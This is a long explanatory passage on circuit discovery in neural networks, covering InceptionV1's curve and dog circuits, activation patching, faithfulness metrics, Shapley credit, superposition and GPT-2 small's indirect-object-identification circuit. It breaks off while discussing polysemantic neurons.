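# Circuit discovery in neural networks: finding the groups of neurons behind a concept, and what the search costs

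## Neurons, circuits and the two meanings of neuron-level attribution

A neural network is a large arithmetic procedure whose settings, called weights, are learned from examples. A person can read every weight and still not know which parts of the procedure produce a given behaviour. Circuit discovery is the search for those parts. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that tries to work back from trained weights to algorithms a person can follow. A circuit is a small set of units in the network, together with the connections between them, that performs one identifiable part of the computation, such as detecting a curve in an image or choosing a verb that agrees with its subject.

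Critics of circuit discovery have repeatedly objected that finding a circuit takes too much time or computing, and that circuits reveal little about individual neurons. Whether these objections hold depends on what counts as a neuron, what it means to credit one, and whose time or computing we measure.

### Neurons and the transformer

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and applies a nonlinear function to the total. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied the image classifier InceptionV1, where that function is ReLU, which turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. With inputs 2 and 3 and weights 1 and −0.5, the total is 0.5, so the neuron's output, called its activation, is also 0.5. If the second input rises to 5, the total drops to −0.5 and the activation is 0. Without the nonlinearity, a stack of layers would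 reduce to a single weighted sum. The nonlinearity also acts on each neuron separately, which gives researchers some reason to study single neurons.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, either in a single neuron or along a direction, which is a weighted combination of many neurons. Some neurons respond to several unrelated features. Olah and colleagues call these neurons polysemantic and describe one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They suspect the cause is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons.

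Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector of numbers, the residual stream, for each token position. Every block of the network reads from that stream and adds to it twice. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the stream after block *i* is

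r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾,

where a⁽ⁱ⁾ comes from the attention heads, which move information between token positions, and m⁽ⁱ⁾ comes from the MLP layer, which works on each position separately. The neurons sit inside the MLP layer. It reads the stream, computes thousands of activations, and then mixes them through a second set of weights into the vector m⁽ⁱ⁾. A neuron is one of the activations before the mixing, and not one entry of m⁽ⁱ⁾. (In the Llama models the activation is a nonlinear function of one weighted sum multiplied by a second weighted sum, a small departure from the textbook neuron.) After the last block the model converts the stream into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and from the logits it gets the probability of each possible next token.

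Language models have far more neurons than attention heads. GPT-2 small, often studied in early work on language models, has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, or 144 in all. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, count 86,016 neurons in six layers of Llama-3.1-8B, which comes to about 459,000 over its 32 layers.

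### Circuits as subgraphs

Researchers treat the network as a graph. The nodes are units, and an edge joins two units when the output of one feeds into the other. A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges that researchers propose as the mechanism of one behaviour. In Olah and colleagues' work on InceptionV1, edges run between adjacent layers and carry the network's own weights. In a transformer, any later component can read what any earlier one added to the residual stream, so edges also skip layers.

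The definition leaves the choice of node open. Olah and colleagues use neurons or directions as nodes. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) presents a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small for finishing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, describes the typical node as an attention head or a whole MLP layer. Arora and colleagues use single neurons and count the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes. The circuits reported in two papers can therefore have nodes of very different sizes.

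### Testing by removal and replacement

The evidence for a circuit comes from changing activity inside the network and observing the effect on its output. Ablation removes a unit's contribution by setting its activation either to zero or to its average over a set of inputs. Wang and colleagues preferred the average because zero is an arbitrary value and later units may rely on a typical level of activity from earlier ones. They also found that setting activations to zero gave noisy results.

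Activation patching replaces a unit's activation with the value it takes on a different input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt with the output of one MLP layer replaced by its saved Louvre value. If the logit for "Paris" rises and the one for "Rome" falls, that layer carries information about which landmark the prompt names. The experimenter repeats this for every layer. Both prompts are English sentences about a location, so patching a layer that carries only this shared information has no effect, whereas ablating it might well damage the answer. Each test overwrites a node or an edge, runs the network and compares the outputs, which takes one forward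 pass (*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2023).

The copying can go in either direction. Noising puts activations from an altered prompt into a run on the original prompt, and shows which activations are necessary for the behaviour. Denoising puts activations from the original prompt into a run on the altered one, and shows which are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two are not symmetric, which matters a good deal when deciding which components are responsible for the behaviour.

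### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Faithfulness measures how much of the behaviour remains when the experimenter ablates or patches everything outside the circuit. Let *m* be a measure of the behaviour, usually the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. Write M for the full model, C for the circuit running alone, and ∅ for the model with every node ablated. The normalised score in Mueller and colleagues, and in Arora and colleagues, is

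faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4.0, the fully ablated model's is 1.0, and the circuit alone gets 3.4. Faithfulness is then (3.4 − 1.0) / (4.0 − 1.0) = 0.8. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the fully ablated model, and 1 means it matches the full model. Scores can exceed 1 because some heads push against the right answer, as Wang and colleagues found, and a circuit that leaves them out may do better than the full model.

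Completeness measures whether the circuit has left out parts that also do the job. Arora and colleagues compute the same fraction, but remove the circuit and keep the rest of the network. If the rest gets 1.3 in the example above, completeness is 0.3 / 3.0 = 0.1, where 0 is the best score. The original test in Wang and colleagues is stricter. It removes the same subset of circuit nodes from both the circuit and the full model, and requires the two to stay close for every possible subset. Their circuit of 26 heads has too many subsets to check, so they tested only some of them. Random subsets and subsets made of one class of head revealed no problem, but a greedy search for bad cases found subsets where the gap reached 87% of the model's original logit difference.

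A circuit is minimal if it has no unnecessary parts. Wang and colleagues accept a node if removing some set of other nodes makes that node matter. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) defines progressively stricter notions. In a locally minimal circuit, removing any single part makes the circuit unfaithful. In a subset-minimal circuit, removing any combination of parts does too. A cardinally minimal circuit is the smallest of all faithful circuits.

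### Two neurons that cover for each other

In a hypothetical network, neurons A and B each output 1, and the network gives the right answer if their sum is at least 1.

| Neurons left in place | Sum | Right answer? |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | yes |
| A only | 1 | yes |
| B only | 1 | yes |
| neither | 0 | no |

Removing either A or B alone changes nothing, so a test that removes one neuron at a time gives both a score of zero, even though removing both destroys the answer. Gradient estimates also miss them, because at a sum of 2 a small change in either neuron doesn't affect the answer. Denoising, which starts with both neurons removed, errs the other way and gives each full credit, because restoring either one alone brings back the whole answer.

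Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) call this an OR gate in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. They argue that search methods based on removal recover such gates only in part, or not at all if they rely on gradients. If a greedy search removes A first, the answer doesn't change, so the search discards A. The answer then depends on B, so the search keeps B. If it had started with B, it would have kept A instead. The resulting one-neuron circuit has a perfect faithfulness score of 1, but its completeness score is also 1, the worst possible, because the discarded neuron still produces the answer. Wang and colleagues' minimality criterion keeps both neurons, since each matters once the other is gone, whereas defining minimality as the smallest faithful circuit keeps only one.

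A fairer division averages over the order of removal. If A goes first, its removal costs nothing and B's costs the whole answer. If B goes first, the costs swap. Over the two orders each neuron gets one half. This is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out what a group has earned together, and Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied it to networks. With V(S) as the performance when only the units in S are left in place, unit *i* out of *n* receives

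φᵢ = (1/n) Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n−1, |S|),

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves *i* out and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of such sets of the same size. For A, the two sets are the empty one, where adding A gains 1, and {B}, where it gains 0; half of their sum is ½. The rule gives interchangeable units equal shares and makes the shares add up to the total, so no other split was open to it.

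A single credit score per neuron does not show how the neurons work together. If we raise the threshold so that the network needs a sum of 2, the pair becomes an AND gate, and removing either neuron destroys the answer. The averaged credit is again one half each, as it was when either neuron was enough on its own. We need the table of subsets to distinguish the two cases.

Removing parts one at a time can also make them look more necessary than they are. Hadad and colleagues give a circuit of three units that output x₂, x₁ and x₁, combined by exclusive-or. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the result is x₂. Removing any one unit breaks the circuit, but removing both copies of x₁ leaves a one-unit circuit that still outputs x₂.

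Exact averaging is impractical for large networks because it needs the performance of every subset of neurons, and *n* neurons have 2ⁿ subsets, which is over a billion for thirty neurons. Ghorbani and Zou therefore sampled random orders, skipped the part of each order where too little of the network was left for it to work, and took further samples only for units whose rank was still in doubt. Their "neurons" are convolutional filters, each of which applies one set of weights across a whole image. On a network with 2,976 filters, their method needed fewer than 10,000 samples for most filters, compared with about 100,000 for plain sampling. In Inception-v3, a later relative of InceptionV1 with 17,216 filters, removing the ten filters with the highest credit cut test accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing twenty cut it to 8%. Removing twenty random filters made no difference. Sampled credit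 therefore picks out units that matter, at least for overall accuracy.

This kind of redundancy occurs in real language models. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the heads that copy the right name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. Shilov and colleagues found a group of six neurons that favours words beginning with a vowel after "an". On the prompts they tested, removing any one of the six barely changed the prediction.

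### Two complaints and three costs

The complaint that circuit analysis does not reach individual neurons can mean two things. The first is that the units are too coarse. Wang and colleagues' circuit consists of attention heads. They did not break down the MLP layers, although knocking out all of the MLP layers after the first made the model unable to do the task. The circuit therefore leaves out whatever the neurons in those layers contribute, and including it requires a finer graph.

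The complaint may also mean that a method finds a group of neurons without establishing what each member contributes. A finer graph does not help with that. A faithfulness score for a list of six neurons measures the six together, and a ranking by the effect of single removals would put A and B from the toy case at the bottom. Establishing each neuron's contribution requires measurements over combinations of the group's members. The two problems are independent, since one could compute exact Shapley values for a handful of attention heads and learn nothing about neurons, or find the right neurons and be unable to tell how much each contributes.

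"Expensive" is also ambiguous, because it can mean three different things. One is the amount of computing the search uses, measured in forward passes (each one run of the network on an input) and backward passes (each one computation of gradients back through it). Patching each neuron of Llama-3.1-8B separately, on one prompt and at one token position, would take about 459,000 forward passes. A gradient estimate scores all of them with one forward and one backward pass, but it is less accurate and cannot detect OR gates, as described above. Computing exact credit within a group of n neurons takes another 2ⁿ runs.

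Some methods also need training before the search can begin. They may train a second network to rewrite the activations as a list of learned features, or train a special model whose circuits are easier to read. Arora and colleagues present avoiding this training as an advantage of working with the model's own neurons. After the search, people still need time to examine the results and work out what the circuit does. Olah and colleagues reported spending thousands of hours studying individual neurons in a vision network far smaller than today's language models. A more efficient search does not by itself shorten this work.

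## Circuits read by hand from a vision network, 2020–2021

InceptionV1 sorts photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. It has around 10,000 distinct neurons, few enough for a group of people to examine one at a time, according to the online journal Distill. In 2020 the journal began a series of short articles on that project, and Chris Olah's team at OpenAI wrote much of it.

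Researchers found these circuits by hand, without a search algorithm. They first worked out what the neurons in two neighbouring layers respond to, then read the weights between them. Olah (2020) insists on that order in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (CNNs are convolutional neural networks, such as InceptionV1). A weight can't be interpreted until one knows what the neurons at both ends of it detect.

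### Three claims

Olah and colleagues began the series with three claims that they called speculative and deliberately stated strongly. The first is that features are the basic units of a neural network, and that each corresponds to a direction (often just one neuron) and can be studied rigorously. The second is that the weights between features form circuits, which can also be studied and understood. The third, universality, is that similar features and circuits form across different models and tasks.

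Many researchers doubted the first claim. Some had argued that image classifiers respond mainly to texture and local patterns, or that the neurons people can interpret matter less than the ones they can't. The worry is reasonable, since a neuron that fires on dog heads might be responding to a kind of fur that appears only there. Olah addresses this possibility for one neuron in a middle layer using feature visualisation, which adjusts an image step by step until the neuron fires as strongly as possible. The resulting image showed a snout, eyes and fur in roughly the arrangement of a head. Everything in such an image is there because it raised the activation, so the image is stronger evidence of what causes the neuron to fire than a collection of photographs that happen to excite it.

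### What ten curve neurons respond to

The team studied curve detectors most closely. Curves are only a small step beyond edges, which nearly everyone agreed that vision networks detect, and they are easy to draw, so an experimenter can produce any test image at will. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, examined ten neurons in a layer called 3b. Each responds to curved lines and boundaries at its own preferred orientation, typically with a radius of around 60 pixels. The claim that these neurons detect curves has four parts:

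- Curves themselves make the neurons fire, and not something that tends to accompany curves.
- Colour, brightness and texture make little difference, and the neurons accept a wide range of radii.
- The neurons have no second meaningful function.
- Together they cover every orientation.

Feature visualisation produced curves every time, even when the researchers rewarded the procedure for generating different kinds of image. To test the neurons on ordinary photographs, they focused on one of the ten, 3b:379, and sampled images at every level of its activation. Cammarata then sorted over 800 of these by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves at an opposing orientation. His labels matched the activation levels well, but many images he had not labelled as curves also made the neuron fire. When the team traced which parts of those images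 caused the firing, they often found faint curves that he had missed. After looking at hundreds of curves, he had begun to see afterimages and could no longer trust his judgement of the subtle ones.

Neuron 3b:379 fires in only 11% of cases, and then mostly weakly, so the number of firings is a poor measure of its contribution. The paper instead weights each activation level by how often it occurs. If a neuron reached 400 on one image in a hundred and 10 on nine others, the single strong response would supply 400 of the total 490, or 82%. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the output of 3b:379. The paper attributes the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. The 55% share is modest support for the claim that the neuron has no second function, and it comes from one labeller and one neuron. The claim therefore relies heavily on the traced pictures, and the paper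 concludes only that any second function would have to be rare.

Simple line drawings of curves at the right orientation raised the neurons' activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above average. The researchers also drew angles and gradually rounded them, and the neurons responded more strongly as the angles came closer to curves. The same drawings exposed a weakness, because barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

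### Families of neurons

When the researchers rotated a photograph of a curve, one neuron gradually stopped firing and the neuron for the next orientation began to fire. Olah and colleagues call these neurons a family, meaning a set of features in one layer that detect small variations of the same thing. Tests on 3b:379 alone can establish only that the network detects curves at one angle, so finding out whether it detects curves at all angles requires testing the whole family. Those tests also show that the ten neurons leave two large gaps in the range of orientations and some smaller ones. *Curve Detectors* attributes the gaps partly to double curve detectors, other neurons in the network that respond to curves at two different orientations.

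Olah's team used their judgement to sort all 1,056 neurons in the first five layers into groups, such as edge detectors, line detectors and colour-contrast detectors. They suspected that some groups reflect real structure in the network and regarded others as convenient categories. They had studied some of the neurons closely and others for only a few minutes.

High-low frequency detectors are neurons that respond to fine, high-frequency patterns on one side of their field of view and coarse, low-frequency patterns on the other. Olah and colleagues think these neurons help to locate the edges of objects, particularly against an out-of-focus background. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) contrasts them with curve detectors, which one would expect a vision system to have and which biologists had already found in the visual cortex of animals. The researchers had not predicted high-low frequency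 detectors, so the discovery is some evidence that the researchers were not just finding what they were looking for.

Families also make circuits easier to explain. If ten neurons are rotated copies of one another, the weights that feed them are rotated copies too, so a person who understands one set of weights understands the others. The researchers call this symmetry "equivariance". According to a summary of the series in Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter, it reduces what has to be explained in the curve circuit by a factor of about 50.

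### The curve circuit and a copy built from scratch

InceptionV1 has curve neurons in four consecutive layers, of which 3b is the third. The curve detectors in 3b are built up from Gabor filters, neurons that detect a short edge at a given angle. Gabor filters feed rudimentary line detectors, which feed line detectors and early curve detectors, and these combine to form the curve detectors in 3b. The neurons also become more selective. Many curve detectors in the two layers before 3b respond weakly to a curve turned by 180 degrees, but those in 3b no longer do. The layer after 3b combines curves into objects. One neuron there looks like a curve detector with odd secondary responses, but the photographs that activate it show the rims of cups and pans seen at an angle. The authors acknowledge that calling it a curve detector or a cup detector is a matter of judgement.

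The last step, from early curves to full ones, shows how to read an algorithm from weights. A 5 × 5 grid of weights, the same at every place in the image, connects each early curve detector to each later one. When the two detectors have similar orientations, the large positive weights in the grid lie along a curve. Early detectors therefore excite the later one when they find pieces of curve running in the right direction at points along its shape. Early detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same curve, so they inhibit the later detector.

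Before the nonlinearity, the later neuron's total at one place in the image is

z = b + Σₖ Σₚ wₖ(p) · aₖ(p),

where *k* runs over the neurons of the previous layer, *p* over the 25 positions of the grid, wₖ(p) is a weight, aₖ(p) an activation and *b* a constant. The neuron fires only if z is positive.

In a hypothetical case, b = 0 and the neuron has only two early detectors as inputs. The matching detector has a weight of 0.5 and an activation of 2 at each of three positions along the curve, so it contributes 3. The opposing detector has a weight of −0.4 and an activation of 1 at each of two positions, so it contributes −0.8. The total is 2.2, and the neuron fires. If the curve bends the other way, the two sets of activations swap. The matching detector then contributes 1 and the opposing detector −2.4, so the total is −1.4 and the neuron does not fire. Without the inhibition, the total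 would be 1 and the neuron would fire weakly on the wrong curve.

To check their reading, the researchers wrote a curve-detecting network themselves. Olah describes a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, ending in curve detectors. Shah puts the size at around 50,000 parameters and says one author chose the values without looking at the original weights. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) then compared how the handwritten and original networks responded to drawn curves. The handwritten neurons' responses approximated those of the original neurons across a range of radii and orientations.

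The working copy is the strongest evidence in the series, because a loose verbal account of a circuit can pass many inspections without being precise enough to build a copy from. Shah notes that the copy lacked the original's robustness to colour and texture, so the account explains how InceptionV1 detects the shape of a curve but omits some of what makes the detector work on real photographs. Olah and colleagues also acknowledge that they do not understand the role of many smaller weights in the original circuit.

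### Dog heads and cars

Higher layers contain circuits for whole objects. ImageNet includes over a hundred breeds of dog, and as a result many neurons in InceptionV1 respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues traced one group of these neurons across four layers. Three of these layers contain two mirrored paths, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. At each step, the neurons in one path inhibit their counterparts in the other, which sharpens the difference. The paths then merge in neurons that respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces.

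The positions of the weights matter here as well. A head excites a neuron for a head with a neck only if it is on the correct side of the neck. In the merging step, the areas of positive weight for left-facing and right-facing heads extend from the centre in different directions, so that the snout ends up at the same point. The researchers had thought the network might respond much more crudely, for example to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. They also mention more direct routes by which parts of a head reach the later detectors, bypassing the two paths, so the circuit is not the only way the network finds dogs.

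Olah reports that removing the neuron for right-facing heads and necks made the network misclassify animals that faced right. The merged neurons respond to either path, much like an OR gate, but the remaining path does not compensate for the removal because the two paths handle different photographs.

In the car circuit, a neuron in a layer called mixed4c responds to cars. The three neurons in the previous layer with the largest weights into it respond to windows, car bodies and wheels. The weights for windows are positive at the top of the car neuron's field of view and those for wheels are positive at the bottom, so the neuron requires these parts to be arranged roughly as they are on a car.

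In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature across several neurons that seem mainly to detect other things, chiefly dogs. This is called superposition. Olah and colleagues suggest that it saves neurons, and that it works because cars and dogs seldom appear in the same photograph, so later layers can tell which one is present. The circuit matters for the argument about polysemantic neurons because the earlier layer had a neuron for cars alone, which shows that the network could separate cars from dogs before it mixed them.

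### Where single neurons earn credit

Between adjacent layers, a neuron's activation can be credited to earlier neurons by simple arithmetic, since each term wₖ(p) · aₖ(p) in the sum is one earlier neuron's contribution from one position. In the example above, the matching detector contributes 3 and the opposing one −0.8. *Curve Detectors* uses this product to trace which neurons in layer 3a made 3b:379 fire on a given photograph. Because each node is a single neuron with its own number, this kind of reading answers both versions of the complaint that circuits reveal little about single neurons.

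In InceptionV1, many of these neurons, including curve detectors, receive input through a narrow intermediate layer with its own nonlinearity. Olah and colleagues multiply the weights into and out of this layer and, as they point out, ignore the nonlinearity, so the calculation is approximate for those neurons. It also measures contributions only to the activation of a curve neuron, which is several layers before the network's decision about what the photograph shows. Tracing contributions to that decision would mean passing through every later nonlinearity, where they no longer simply add up.

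Polysemantic neurons cause a more serious difficulty. Feature visualisation shows that the cat-and-car neuron described earlier, 4e:55, responds to separate targets with no subtle property in common. Researchers can still compute what 4e:55 contributes to a later neuron on a particular photograph, but they can't interpret its weight as a connection between specific features, because the same weight applies to both cats and cars. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, a single weight represents 25 possible connections between features, which nobody can examine separately. The car feature is also spread across several neurons in that layer, so the credit assigned to any one of them covers only part of the feature.

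Olah and colleagues called polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one thing, a major challenge for their programme. They hoped either to unfold a network so that each neuron responded to only one thing, or to train networks that never develop polysemantic neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) describes polysemantic neurons as a roadblock for any circuit analysis based on neurons.

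Gorton re-examined the early layers with sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that express a layer's activations using a few features from a larger dictionary. The features included curve detectors for some of the orientations missing from the original family. A double curve neuron split mainly into three features: a detector for each of its two orientations and a leftover double detector. The leftover detector shrank as Gorton strengthened the penalty that keeps the number of active features low, which suggests it was an artifact of the method. A second-layer neuron that Olah's team could not classify split into features for brightness gradients of various orientations, colour contrasts and edge-like patterns.

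These are selected examples from what Gorton calls a very early report, but they bear on the most careful analysis in the series. Months of work on ten neurons had correctly identified what those neurons do, but missed some curve features because the network stored them across several neurons. The new method also took work, as Gorton had to train the autoencoders on 5 billion activations before there were any features to examine.

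### The same features in other networks

Olah and colleagues suspected that different networks learn similar features and circuits, a claim called universality, but they had little evidence for it and described what they had as anecdotal. They had found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four vision networks of different design (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network), and had seen a few such low-level features form in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. Proper support would require characterising several features carefully in many models, then finding the same pattern of weights between them in each. They left open whether other features recur across networks as these simple visual ones seemed to. If every network had its own features, researchers would have to start again with each one. Olah and colleagues thought circuit research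 could survive this, but only by concentrating on a few important models, and researchers would have to hope that those models stopped changing every year.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traces a curve feature back through a vision transformer, an architecture very different from InceptionV1's. Colour-contrast features combine into a line detector, lines into a curve detector, and curves and lines into a more complex curve detector. The sequence resembles the one in InceptionV1. This is a single circuit for a simple shape, so it adds to the evidence for low-level features but does not help answer the question about dogs and cars.

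### The human cost, and the charge of being too qualitative

Researchers' time, rather than computing power, limited this work. Olah estimated that by mid-2020, after thousands of hours of work, the team understood about 3,000 of the network's 10,000 neurons quite well, including around 80% of those in the early layers. Studying the curve family was supposed to take a week but took months, and Cammarata and colleagues came to believe that a complete investigation of ten neurons would fill a book.

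The researchers do not accept that every neuron would take as much work as the curve neurons. In their experience, feature visualisations and a set of photographs usually make a family's main function clear at a glance, and they had understood the basics of the curve neurons the first time they saw them. They spent months confirming and refining that first impression. The labour is hard to summarise in one figure because a plausible label for a neuron took minutes or less, while evidence that could persuade a sceptic took far longer. The claim that first impressions are usually right rests mainly on the families that the researchers went on to study in depth.

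The method seemed unlikely to scale to large models. Olah said in the same talk that nobody understood any non-trivial neural network, and he listed analyzing very large models as an open problem. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model by current standards, has about 46 times as many neurons as InceptionV1. Shah was impressed that anyone could understand 50,000 parameters well enough to rebuild them, but noted that large language models had billions.

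Olah and colleagues knew that some of their peers considered this kind of work too qualitative to count as science. They replied that the discovery of cells under the microscope was also a qualitative result, yet it changed biology. They also argued that interpretability had not yet settled what to study or how to judge results, and that it could borrow its standards from natural science, where claims must be open to refutation. Circuits do well by that standard, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. For a small enough circuit, the prediction becomes a matter of mathematics.

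The comparison with cells shows that qualitative work can be important, but not that this work is. A better argument is that claims about circuits can be refuted, and building the curve network by hand and removing the right-facing dog neuron are tests of this kind. The authors conceded that a claim about a circuit that anyone can check is much narrower than a claim about how the whole model behaves. But they believed that with enough effort people could break statements about a model's behaviour down into statements about its circuits.

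## From neurons to attention heads and learned features, 2022–2026

Neurons turned out to be much harder to interpret in language models than in InceptionV1. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) observe that neurons in large language models rarely seem to correspond to clean features. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. From 2022, much of the work on language-model circuits therefore used units other than the neuron. Some researchers moved to larger units, namely attention heads and whole MLP layers. Others trained a second network to separate the features that neurons mix together.

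### Three features in two units

Olah's team had suspected superposition in InceptionV1. Elhage and colleagues produced it in networks small enough to check completely. They trained each network to compress a list of features *x* into a shorter vector *h* and then recover the list:

h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each column of W is the direction that stands for one feature. With three equally important and equally rare features and only two hidden units, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle:

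w₁ = (1, 0),  w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87),  w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

Let *b* be zero. If only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, the two units have activations (1, 0). Multiplying these by the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the network recovers feature 1 exactly. If features 1 and 2 are both present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the network recovers both features at half strength. If all three are present, the directions cancel and the network recovers nothing.

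The benefit of this trade-off depends on how often features coincide. Suppose each feature is present in 5% of inputs, independently of the others. Two or more then coincide in about 0.7% of inputs. A network that gave two features a unit each and ignored the third would fail on the 5% of inputs where the third appears. If each feature were present in half of all inputs, two or more would coincide as often as the third appeared, and the advantage would be gone. Consistent with this, the trained networks represented only as many features as they had units when features were common, and more as features became rarer.

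The hidden units in this example have no nonlinearity, so they are not quite neurons. When Elhage and colleagues added one, features lined up with individual neurons more often, though rare features still shared neurons. Some networks contained both single-feature and polysemantic neurons. They also trained networks with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 inputs. Computing an absolute value exactly takes two neurons, one for positive inputs and one for negative, so 40 neurons would cover 20 inputs. When non-zero inputs were rare enough, the networks handled more inputs than they had neurons, with some error. Superposition can therefore affect how networks compute with features as well as how they store them. Elhage and colleagues were cautious about how much of this, especially the neat geometry, carries over to real models.

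The triangle shows why superposition makes weights hard to read. Suppose a neuron in the next layer detects feature 2 by using that feature's direction as its weights, −0.5 from the first unit and 0.87 from the second. The first weight is −0.5 because feature 2 drives the first unit to −0.5. The product of the two is +0.25, a quarter of the signal by which the later neuron detects feature 2. A researcher who had labelled the first unit a detector of feature 1, because it responds most strongly to that feature, would wrongly conclude that the network uses feature 1 to inhibit the later neuron. Reading the connection correctly requires knowing the directions of the features, which the individual weights don't reveal.

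Labels can also be misleading. In the absolute-value networks, many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for several others. Nearly all of such a neuron's strongest activations come from its main feature, while its weaker ones come from a mixture of features. Elhage and colleagues note that earlier studies of language models had found similar neurons, which seem interpretable until someone examines their weaker activations.

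### Attention heads as the unit

Researchers can avoid the mixing inside MLP layers by choosing larger units. The best-known example is the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small for indirect object identification, the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A model can get the answer by finding the names, discarding the one that appears twice and outputting the other. The researchers generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

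At each position, an attention head forms a query, compares it with the keys at that position and every earlier one, and copies information from the positions that match best. Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the output with a technique they call path patching. They replaced one head's output with its value from a sentence containing three unrelated names, but only along the direct path to a chosen target, and held the other heads at their original values. If the logit difference changed, the head affected that target directly. They first targeted the logits to find the heads that write the answer, then targeted those heads' queries, and continued in this way towards the input.

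The 26 heads fall into seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | At the second "John", look back to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", look at the word after the first "John" and give the same signal |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At the end of the sentence, steer the name movers away from "John" |
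| Name mover | 3 | Look at "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over if the name movers are removed |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they look at |

Wang and colleagues checked these roles in several ways. Name movers put 59% of their attention on the right name. When they passed a name through only a name mover's copying weights, the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

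They also separated two signals that the S-inhibition heads send: which name is repeated, and where it first appeared. By patching in outputs from sentences with changed names or a changed order, they found that the logit difference is roughly

2.31p + 0.99t,

where *p* (position) and *t* (name) are 1 for the original signal and −1 for a reversed one. With both reversed, the formula gives −3.3 and the measured value was −3.16. The model therefore avoids "John" mainly by its position in the sentence.

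The complete circuit achieved 87% of the model's logit difference. It also helped the researchers design inputs that cause errors. Since the circuit relies on detecting repetition, they added a sentence that repeats the right name, such as "Mary had a good day." GPT-2 small then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Repeating the wrong name instead had no such effect. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these inputs could have been found without the circuit, and that they did not fully understand why the inputs work. They also lacked time for some of the checks they wanted to make on the duplicate-token and induction heads.

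Researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses learned features to study GPT-2 small's mistakes on it. It reports 79.7% accuracy, well below the 99.3% in Wang and colleagues. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the model only ranked the right name above the other one.

### What one block per MLP layer hides

Wang and colleagues treated each MLP layer of GPT-2 small, which contains 3,072 neurons, as one block. When they removed the blocks one at a time, only the first seemed to matter much. But when they removed the other eleven together, the logit difference fell from 3.56 to −1.1, so "John" now had the higher logit. Neurons A and B in the earlier toy example compensated for each other's removal in the same way. The experiment shows that something in those eleven layers is necessary, but not which of their roughly 34,000 neurons are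 involved.

The choice of unit also affects what an edge between heads represents. Path patching holds the other attention heads fixed but recomputes the MLP layers, so a "direct" connection between two heads includes whatever the neurons between them do. An arrow from an S-inhibition head to a name mover could represent an effect that passes through thousands of neurons, none of which appear in the diagram.

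### Features learned by a second network

Bricken and colleagues first tried to train language models without superposition. They gave up because neurons can be polysemantic even when superposition is impossible, and instead left the neurons as they were and looked for directions in their activations. For example, a model might have one neuron that either fires or doesn't, and four equally likely features that each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires for just one feature, the model predicts that token perfectly and otherwise assigns equal probability to the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for two features, the model always assigns equal probability to two tokens and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

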